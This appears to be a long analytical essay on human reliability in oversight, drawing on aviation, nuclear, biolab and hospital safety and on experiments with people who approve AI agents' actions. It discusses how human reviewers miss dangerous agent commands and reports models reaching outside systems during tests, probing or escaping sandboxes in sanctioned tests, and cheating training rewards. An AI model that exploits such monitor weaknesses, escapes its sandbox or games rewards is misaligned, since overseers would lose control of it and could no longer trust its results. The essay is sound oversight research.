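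The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for it, but NASA runs it and removes the names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens. People choose whether to report, so a rise in reports can mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots are more willing to report. The reports are better evidence of how an error can happen, and a single clear account may justify redrawing a confusing chart.

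Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in September 2026 that AI companies should learn from accidents as aviation does. According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), he told a technology conference that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" and named the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, as examples to follow. Later that week, The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI had pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days.

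Public disclosure could let one AI company learn from another's mistake, a chance that nobody gave TWA. But OpenAI set its own deadline, whereas an airline can't decide whether the NTSB will investigate its crash. At the same conference, Altman also said he was confident that the industry could develop AI safely, according to *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. Aviation is a weak precedent for leaving safety to the industry, because the two agencies that Altman praised are part of the government.

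Near misses are also harder for a company to learn about than accidents. A company can announce that a model reached the internet because it already knows about the event. When an engineer notices an open connection before a model uses it, the company finds out only if the engineer reports it, and that probably depends on what happened to the last person who reported a near miss. Aviation protects people who report near misses by sending their reports to an agency that neither employs nor regulates them. If AI companies wanted to report rates as well as individual incidents, they would also have to publish how many tests they ran.

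### Error-prevention tools at nuclear plants

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) adapts practices from commercial nuclear power for the department's own laboratories and weapons sites. Workers in both industries use a set of simple tools:

- In a **pre-job briefing**, the team discusses the task, the steps most likely to go wrong and what to do if they do.
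- In **self-checking**, a worker pauses before acting, compares the label on the equipment with the procedure, acts, and confirms the result.
- In a **peer check**, a colleague confirms that the worker has the right component before the worker touches it.
- In **three-way communication**, the listener repeats an instruction back, and the speaker confirms or corrects it.
- In **place-keeping**, the worker marks each step of a procedure on completing it, so that an interruption doesn't lead to a skipped or repeated step.

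The handbook describes an error that self-checking might catch. An electrician replaced the bulb that showed whether a hydraulic system was on. The electrician knew it was unsafe to start the system while people were working on it, but pressed the switch anyway, out of habit, to see whether the new bulb lit up. The department calls retraining after this kind of error a waste of time and an insult to the worker.

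The handbook also gives error figures for skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based work. They look like a set of measurements, but the notes trace them to very different places:

| Type of work | Chance of error | Origin of that figure | Share of errors in the nuclear industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Less than 1 in 10,000, in ideal conditions | A British government committee's report of 1991 | 25% |
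| Rule-based | About 1 in 1,000 | The THERP handbook of 1983 | 60% |
| Knowledge-based | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 2 | A conversation with James Reason in 1997 | 15% |

In that conversation, Reason described the odds in knowledge-based work as about even "if you're good". The shares in the last column come from a consultancy's internal study in 2000. The handbook also puts about 90% of a person's daily activities at the skill-based level, a figure taken from a newspaper article about hypnotherapy. The order of the three error rates is plausible and consistent with the base rates in HEART, but these figures should not be used in calculations as if they were measured.

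The figures still illustrate how far a share of errors can differ from an error rate. Suppose they are right and a plant records 100 errors, divided as in the table. Its staff must have performed at least 250,000 skill-based actions to make 25 errors, and about 60,000 rule-based actions to make 60. At an error rate of 1 in 10, only 150 knowledge-based actions would produce the other 15. Knowledge-based work would then have by far the highest error rate but the smallest share of the errors, because people do so little of it.

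The department warns its scientists that research isn't "knowledge-based" just because researchers know a lot. Rasmussen's term describes people who don't understand their situation, and the handbook suggests that "lack of knowledge" would be a better name. A controlled experiment depends on doing most things in a familiar way so that only one thing is new. The department suggests that good researchers are unusually skilled at routine work, which frees them to think about the rest. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but it applies well to a laboratory where most of an experiment consists of copying files, setting permissions and launching jobs.

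The nuclear industry has also adapted its tools for office work. A presentation by EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, describes an industry guide to preventing errors by engineers and other knowledge workers. For unfamiliar problems, the department's handbook recommends technical briefings, planning, structured decision-making and peer review instead of self-checking alone.

Evidence that the tools reduce accidents is thin. American nuclear plants have had far fewer significant events since the 1980s, but after Three Mile Island they also rewrote emergency procedures, redesigned control rooms and bought realistic simulators. No group of plants went without the tools for comparison. Some of the tools also have an obvious weakness. A peer checker who stands beside the worker, reads the same label and expects the same result could easily be as dependent as the second sandbox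 checker in the earlier example.

The department itself ranks these tools below physical protection, because controls that rely on people, such as procedures and verification, are less reliable than an interlock that makes the wrong action impossible. In the electrician's case, a locked power supply would have been better than any amount of self-checking. The department also calls it a bad strategy to focus only on reducing errors, because fewer errors just lengthen the time between accidents, while overlapping defences can keep an error from becoming serious.

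### Human error in biology incidents

In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019), Lynn Klotz used two sets of American records to estimate how often human error caused incidents that could have exposed staff to pathogens. Laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens reported 749 incidents to the Federal Select Agent Program from 2009 to 2015, and Klotz attributed 594 of them (79.3%) to human error. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) received reports of 128 incidents involving genetically modified pathogens from 2004 to 2017, of which 86 (67.2%) were due to human error.

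The smaller set, from the NIH, is better evidence about causes because its reports often ran to several dozen pages, so Klotz could classify each incident separately. For the 749 incidents, Klotz had only summary categories, such as needlesticks, spills and animal bites, and assigned whole categories to human error. To be cautious, Klotz counted every failure of protective equipment as an equipment defect.

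Klotz divided by the number of incidents, not by the number of opportunities for error, so neither percentage is a human error probability. The share attributed to human error can rise when safety improves. Suppose a laboratory had 100 incidents in a year and people caused 80 of them. If better ventilation reduced the other 20 to 5, human error would account for 94% of the total, even though the staff worked exactly as before.

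Laboratories had reported to the NIH only sporadically, but Klotz argued in *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019) that this was unlikely to affect the percentage of incidents caused by human error, because missing reports would reduce the number of human errors and the total number of incidents by the same factor. That is true only if people are as likely to report their own mistakes as a broken machine. Suppose a laboratory had 900 incidents caused by people and 100 caused by equipment. If staff reported a third of the human errors and all of the equipment failures, the records would show 300 human errors in 400 incidents, or 75% instead of 90%. The volunteers who pipetted glowing liquid for Kim and colleagues noticed at most about half of their mistakes, so even honest staff could underreport their own errors in this way.

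The reporting rules also differ. The NIH required a report of every spill of a genetically modified pathogen, whereas the select agent programme did not require one for a spill inside a safety cabinet, because there had been no exposure. The two percentages therefore describe somewhat different events, and there is little reason to expect them to match, though it is mildly reassuring that both are high.

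About 68% of the human errors in the NIH reports were skill-based, 25% were rule-based and 3% were knowledge-based. The first two shares were almost reversed in the nuclear reports. The difference may be partly because laboratory staff spend much of their day handling needles and small containers, and partly because people notice a needlestick immediately, while a poor decision may never appear in an incident report. Klotz didn't need an error rate to suggest, from the details of the incidents, that staff could transfer liquids with blunt plastic needles and move containers on carts instead of by hand.

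The records are weakest for the most important events. The NIH reports included 11 infections that staff caught at work and that nobody detected or reported at the time. Klotz could confirm human error in only three, because neither the workers nor their employers knew how the other eight had happened. In one group of cases from 2004, three researchers fell ill with confirmed or probable tularaemia, a serious bacterial disease. They could not have reported the exposure, because they thought they were handling a weakened vaccine strain and did not know that a dangerous strain had contaminated their stock.

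Whether an incident counts as human error can also depend on how far investigators trace its causes. An American military laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years, believing it had killed the bacteria. Klotz treats such failures as human errors because reliable methods for killing pathogens exist. But the Defense Department's 2015 inquiry found that scientists lacked good enough evidence on how to kill anthrax spores and confirm that they were dead. If so, staff could have followed their procedure correctly and still shipped live bacteria.

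The later review of 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021 linked about the same share to procedural errors as Klotz did, and it lacked the same denominator. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* judged that information about such events remained insufficient even in well-resourced countries. Laboratories may record an accident internally without reporting it elsewhere, and workers may keep quiet for fear of reprisals. Chatham House also wanted investigators to look at senior managers who ignore concerns or prevent staff from doing the job properly, whose role goes unrecorded when an incident form names only the person who had the accident.

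### A hospital programme and its reported results

Hospitals have tried harder than most organisations to copy aviation and nuclear power. One such programme was at Genesis Health System in the United States. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, by Arnold, doubted the programme's fall to zero serious events. *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (Cropper, Harb and colleagues, 2018) described the result as "a steady drop" over nine years.

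Genesis introduced safety rounds, oversight teams, short team meetings, safety coaches, recognition for staff who caught problems, education and a set of strict rules. These overlapped, so we can't tell from the results which of them worked. A serious event was a deviation from the standard of care that reached a patient and caused more than minor temporary harm. The count came from staff reports that a risk specialist reviewed, so it left out any serious event that nobody reported. Doctors had no formal training in reporting and usually told a nurse, who entered the event for them.

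Hospitals miss a lot of harm in this way. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) searched hospitals' own systems for harm events that an earlier government study had found. *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events* reports that half were missing. A companion memo gives the figure as 49%, compared with 86% in a similar exercise published in 2012. A hospital that matched those averages and harmed 100 patients every year would have gone from recording 14 events a year to recording 51, with no change in the care.

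Genesis may well have become safer, but the programme had no comparison group, and the people responsible for its success also decided which events to count. Random checks of patients' records by outsiders would have been much stronger evidence.

Studies of other hospitals are less encouraging than the Genesis report. In *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026) found 11 studies published since 2016 and concluded that high-reliability programmes were associated with fewer adverse events. That conclusion seems generous given the evidence. Serious safety events fell by 32% over three years across 32 children's hospitals, but that study compared the same hospitals before and after. The strongest design compared 18 American veterans' facilities that had started a programme with 121 that had not. Staff at the 18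 reported more safety events and rated parts of their culture more highly, but serious events did not differ significantly between the two groups. Recorded adverse events rose slightly at the 18 and fell at the other 121, perhaps because staff at the 18 had become more willing to report them.

*The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) compared 25 children's hospitals and found no link between their overall reliability scores and serious harm, but hospitals with better scores for safety culture had less harm. That could mean culture protects patients, or that staff think well of their culture when few patients get hurt. Safety culture was also one of several scores the researchers tested, and only 25 of the 95 hospitals they invited were in the results. *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization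 implementation* found no significant association between high-reliability programmes at veterans' facilities and injuries to staff who lift and move patients, but did find that adequate staffing mattered.

A target of zero serious events can make the reporting problem worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to leave events unreported. Thomas (2019), in *The harms of promoting ‘Zero Harm’*, proposed that hospitals concentrate on managing risk instead of pursuing absolute safety. An AI developer that rewarded teams for a quarter without incidents would also tempt them not to report incidents.

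The veterans' hospitals could make their comparison because they adopted the programme in stages, starting in 2019, 2021 and 2022. A developer could also introduce peer checks or briefings in stages, on a smaller scale, choosing at random which teams go first and changing one practice at a time. It could then plant the same faults in every team's work and compare how many each team catches, whether or not anyone files a report.

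## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Someone who approves its actions may see hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one. Radar operators, airport screeners and radiologists do similar work, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s. Experiments on people who review AI agents are few and much newer.

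### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrol flights missed German submarines more often as the flight went on. Norman Mackworth began investigating the problem in 1943 (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He designed a test that was as monotonous as the operators' work. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step each second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements, and participants had to report each skip (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*).

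Participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour session, then more slowly for the rest, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter. Later researchers found a similar decline in many other tasks, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

Participants who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered completely. Mackworth also told some participants to expect more signals after an hour and to be on high alert then, but this made no difference. Others had to listen for a telephone call, and they improved sharply when they received one urging them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as a helpful interruption and say that simply urging people to pay attention had no effect.

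Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. People may become worse at distinguishing signals from everything else, or they may become less willing to report a doubtful one. The standard model of detection treats the evidence from harmful and harmless cases as two overlapping bell curves, and the observer flags any case whose evidence exceeds a chosen cut-off. For example, a reviewer might start by flagging 80% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones. If the reviewer raises the cut-off until they flag only 2% of harmless actions, they will flag only 53% of harmful ones, although their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed. An employer might partly reverse that shift by making false alarms more acceptable. If the reviewer has instead become worse at telling the two apart, a rest is more likely to help.

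Klein and Feltmate raise another possibility, that people sometimes stop watching the display. They might close their eyes, or look at it while thinking about something else.

Reading an agent's requests is less monotonous than watching a pointer, so reviewers may not tire at the rate Mackworth observed. The National Research Council's chapter describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, though they still missed signals. In another experiment, which used three displays, performance began to decline immediately.

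### Rare targets

Mackworth's participants had only a moment to notice each skip. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, radiologists and baggage screeners can study an image until they choose to move on. They still miss more targets when targets are rare.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran an experiment using an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

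Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same problem among specialists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work (as many as 30%, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*) than in the single session. Both settings used the same mammograms, so harder images can't explain the difference.

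According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, searchers become less willing to report one and look at fewer objects before giving up. Being less willing to report can be sensible, because a report is less likely to be right when targets are rare. Suppose AI agents make 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. A reviewer who flags 80% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones will catch 80 harmful requests and raise 9,990 false alarms. With a stricter cut-off for flagging, the same reviewer might catch 53 harmful requests and raise about 2,000 false alarms. If colleagues complain about every false alarm, the reviewer has good reason to prefer the stricter cut-off, even if the company would rather catch the other 27 harmful requests.

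### Trust in automation that is usually right

People also check automated systems less carefully when the systems have been working well. Psychologists call this complacency if people monitor the system less often than they should and performance suffers as a result.

In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated flight while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it varied. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this kind of research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

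*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes another experiment, in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people who did the job manually. Operators of systems that fail only once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

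Over-trust doesn't necessarily make a more reliable system more dangerous. Suppose one system makes one harmful error in every 100 actions and its overseer catches half of them, while another makes one in every 10,000 and its overseer catches only a tenth. Over 10,000 actions, the first system and its overseer let 50 errors through, and the second pair let through about one. But the second overseer misses most of the system's errors, so a company would be wrong to count that person as a strong second layer of defence.

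In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) apply this idea to current AI systems. They hypothesize that people rely on a system a little more after each good result, and that severe failures are too rare to correct this growing reliance. They have not measured this effect.

### Experiments on people who approve AI agents' actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has usually asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these requests led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

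Most of the requests were probably safe, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic needed some that it knew were dangerous.

It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and had them work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

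An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 it missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the check's, so the testers and the check may have had trouble with some of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even so, 17% is a poor result for people who had barely started.

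In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display would help reviewers with requests that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what came before. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but the agent copies the individual invoices into a file and asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

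The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
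| The details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the log also seemed to help, but the adjusted estimate of its effect ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 more. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each arrangement.

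A reviewer with 200 requests a day would spend about 54 minutes reviewing them with the shortest description and 1 hour 51 minutes with the rearranged display. The extra hour may be worth it, but people who take longer over each request could tire after fewer of them. The volunteers made only 12 decisions, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last all day. They also saw far more unsafe requests than most real reviewers would, and the baggage and mammogram results suggest that they would miss a larger share if unsafe requests were rare.

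Many users avoid reviewing an agent's requests by allowing everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and links 105 of them to weaknesses in user review. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For instance, a request to run an installation script looks routine but doesn't show what is in the script. These are counts of reports, so they can't show how often unattended agents cause trouble.

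### Reliable at the task, unreliable at the detection

A tester who approved 50 harmless requests and then the dangerous command was right 98% of the time, but that figure is useless as a measure of safety because only the decision about the dangerous command mattered.

Reviewing requests is a routine task, but noticing a harmful request is a rare event within it. The two need separate error probabilities:

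*chance of missing harm = harmful requests approved ÷ harmful requests seen*

*chance of a false alarm = harmless requests rejected ÷ harmless requests seen*

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the other 999 almost entirely determine the overall error rate. A reviewer who never rejects a harmless request but misses 86.4% of harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, will average fewer than one error per 1,000 requests. An analyst who saw only that overall rate might think the reviewer was very dependable.

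More experience may not make reviewers much better at spotting dangerous commands. With practice, approving a request can become as automatic as riding a bicycle, which Rasmussen calls skill-based work. Spotting a dangerous command may require the reviewer to stop and work out what it would do, and reviewers get little practice at that from a long series of harmless requests. They also learn, correctly, that the next request is probably harmless.

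The higher rejection rate for plans (39%, compared with 3% for individual commands) fits this explanation. A user who often finds something wrong with a plan has a reason to read the next one. Plans may also be longer, more interesting or worse than individual commands, so the difference is only suggestive.

Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an essay by a consultant in the field, proposes treating how often a system needs human intervention as a performance shaping factor. It quotes Peter Hancock's warning that if a system rarely requires a response, "people will rarely respond when required." It doesn't give a multiplier for this factor, and one would be hard to choose.

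In the earlier sandbox example, a single checker had about a 4% chance of letting at least one connected test through in 500. If the rarity of open connections raised the checker's miss rate fourfold, as in Wolfe's baggage task, that chance would rise to about 16%. But a large red message saying that the sandbox is online would be much easier to notice than a weapon in a crowded bag, so the increase might be far smaller, and an analyst would have to measure it.

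### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If people get worse as they review more, asking them to check everything could be a mistake. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model to explore this. Software gives each of an agent's proposed actions a risk score, allows the ones with low scores, and sends the rest to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity. After that, each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%:

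*reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), kept between 0.2 and 1*

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 100% reliable for the first 25 actions, 60% reliable on the 45th, and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. If the software had kept ten earlier harmless actions out of the queue, the 45th action would have been the 35th, and the reviewer would have been 80% reliable on it.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by a programming agent, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Turan classed 83 as needing approval or a block, so these counted as dangerous in the model. The table compares sending every action to the reviewer with sending only the share that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

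| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the software sent every action to the reviewer, and 42% got through when it sent only 64% of actions. The 42% includes dangerous actions that the software allowed without review, but the reviewer caught enough additional ones to more than make up for them.

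Turan simulated the reviewers rather than testing people. Turan assumed that reviewers tire and chose how quickly, and the advantage of sending them fewer actions follows from that assumption. In the same model, a reviewer who never tired would miss nothing, even if the software sent every action for review.

Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree about what was risky, using three AI personas as the reviewers. One was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45 safe. This shows that AI personas can disagree, but not how often human reviewers would.

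Some of the model's assumptions look unrealistic given the experiments. It has no rest breaks, although a half-hour break completely restored the performance of Mackworth's participants. It also assumes that fresh reviewers are perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If real reviewers start at 17% and fall to 5%, keeping them fresh can raise the share they catch by at most 12 percentage points. A company might then do better to improve the information reviewers see or give more of the job to software.

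The model is still useful because it shows that, before deciding how much to send to reviewers, a company would need to measure how quickly those reviewers get worse and how well its software can recognise harmless actions. On Turan's difficult examples, the software would have to send nearly all the safe actions to a person to avoid allowing any dangerous ones, which would defeat the purpose of filtering.

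### Remedies for overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors, and separating reviewers from people who benefit when an action goes ahead. They draw on earlier research but do not test these measures on people who oversee AI agents. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective human oversight of AI.

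Breaks have the best support, at least for simple watching tasks. Besides Mackworth's result, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people watched a clock-like display while responding to flashes of light. A 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance on both tasks. An employer could easily try such breaks with reviewers.

Rotating reviewers between tasks might help for a similar reason, but the clock experiments tested rest and interruptions, not rotation itself. A reviewer who moves from one approval queue to another may not get much relief. Switching to writing or building something seems more promising, though this too is a guess.

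The evidence for limiting how many requests each person reviews comes from Turan's simulation and the decline among Anthropic's testers. A developer could test a limit directly by randomly assigning reviewers to sessions of 25, 50 or 100 requests and planting the same harmful request near the end of each.

Anthropic's automated check reduces the load differently, by deciding most cases itself. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. These requests follow repeated signs of trouble, so the user has more reason to be suspicious. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned, so part of the difference may come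 from the kind of work they were doing.

Researchers have tested planted test cases more directly, but mostly in visual search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. In the basic version, 10% of 250 images contained a T, and the students got no feedback. The other version added 50 images with feedback. For about half of the students, all 50 contained a T and were scattered through the task. These students found more of the original Ts with the extra images than without them, and raised almost no false alarms.

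When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting extra Ts mainly helped them find Ts. Eye-tracking suggested that they were looking more at shapes that resembled Ts, rather than searching more thoroughly. A company that plants obvious file deletions may therefore make its reviewers better at spotting deletions but no better at noticing a subtle data leak.

It may also need many planted cases. The students improved because targets seemed more common, and the 50 scattered images had raised the share containing a T from 10% to 25%. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, a company would have to add 110 harmful ones for every 1,000 real requests to bring the share to 10%. Reviewers would then spend about a tenth of their time on planted requests.

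This complicates the use of planted faults to measure how often people miss real ones. If a developer plants many, its reviewers become more alert, and the measured miss rate applies only while the planting continues. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their 100 mammograms over nine months. A developer should plant cases sparingly to measure the miss rate accurately, but may need a steady supply to improve detection.

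Many airports already use planted threats. Their software adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells the screener at once if they spot it. Becker and colleagues note that the main purposes have been training and monitoring, and that screeners whose monthly results fall too low must retrain. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of testing is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

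Other remedies for missed rare targets have been disappointing. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only short periods in which targets were common and people got feedback helped, and these also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. Results for two searchers are mixed, and two reviewers who share the same expectations may miss the same things. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that showing people where they had looked did not help them search.

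The effect of rarity did disappear when researchers asked people to pick the item in each image that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. People then had something to find every time. But the misses returned when another team also asked people to say whether the item they had picked was a target. An AI developer could ask reviewers to identify the riskiest action in each batch of 20. This would at least make them look for one, but they would still have to decide whether to stop it.

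Mitchell and colleagues sensibly argue that the reviewer should not be the person who benefits from the work, because a programmer who wants an agent to finish a job has a reason to approve its next step. They do not report a trial of this separation. Rewards can affect how well people search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though a target's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands even though they had no code of their own to ship. They may have wanted to finish the session, and an independent reviewer with a long queue might have the same motive.

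## What staff at AI developers do repeatedly

In 2023, Koessler and Schuett thought that AI companies had no routine tasks in which a mistake could lead to catastrophe. That was a fair reading of what developers were publishing then. By the autumn of 2026, however, developers had described several such tasks, and Anthropic had admitted that its staff sometimes got one of them wrong.

### From occasional evaluations to standing checks

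OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's first published plan for handling severe risks, made a team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and for summarising the results in regular reports to an advisory group. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that early ones typically called for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. A mistake in an evaluation could mislead a company's leaders about what a model could do, but any harm still depended on what the leaders decided and how people used the model. Leaving a sandbox open to the internet also mattered less when the model inside could do little with the connection.

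AI developers' safety policies still lacked detail in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. On the risk of losing control of a model, developers mostly described research they hoped to do. HRA analysts need procedures to analyse, and these documents contained few. However, Stelling and colleagues warn that the documents may not reflect what staff actually do. Security staff probably always had routine tasks, because they already had to control access to the models.

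By 2026 the models had become much more dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Leaving that model's sandbox connected to the internet is a far more serious error than the same mistake was in 2023. Developers had also added safeguards that people have to operate, partly because several models had reached outside systems during tests that summer.

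More such work may follow. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about the risk, though OpenAI called that an aspiration and doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Writing a safety case takes judgement, but confirming that it describes the model and sandbox staff are about to use is a routine check with a right answer.

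### Anthropic's checks on cybersecurity evaluations

Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally used software to review a sample of the transcripts afterwards. On 31 August it described stricter practices. It follows these itself and has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the same.

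The most clearly routine of these tasks is verifying the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox should allow one outside connection, to the model, and the access keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. An evaluator can check whether the settings match this description. One evaluation can include hundreds or thousands of runs, so a team may make far fewer checks than runs, and a single missed fault could expose every run in the evaluation.

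Evaluators are also supposed to confirm that the model can solve the task in principle, because agents that face an impossible task often look for another way to complete it. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than telling the model that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the connection is open, but a model that was told it had no access may doubt that the internet it has found is real. A colleague could check the wording in a minute.

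Testing the sandbox itself takes more skill. Evaluators first have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration, then tell it to try to escape and to stop and report if it succeeds. They do this without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Because the model is trying to escape, an error in the outer sandbox matters more here than in an ordinary test.

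When Anthropic's blocking software alerts a person that a model has probed its sandbox, the task has already ended, so the person can take the time to identify the cause correctly. If they dismiss a real weakness as a glitch, they could restart the evaluation with that weakness still in the sandbox.

When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic works with the outside evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope. They can't judge this from a list of settings, so an analyst should treat it as a separate task from the ordinary check.

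### Reviewing training environments

Anthropic's clearest example of a routine task that people got wrong is judging whether its software has flagged a training environment correctly. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Misconfigurations and flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating were accumulating faster than staff could fix or remove them.

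In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It wrote a specification that every environment must now meet, asked the staff who owned the environments to test and repair them, and rebuilt the review process. It required staff to re-certify each repaired environment before using it in another training run. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

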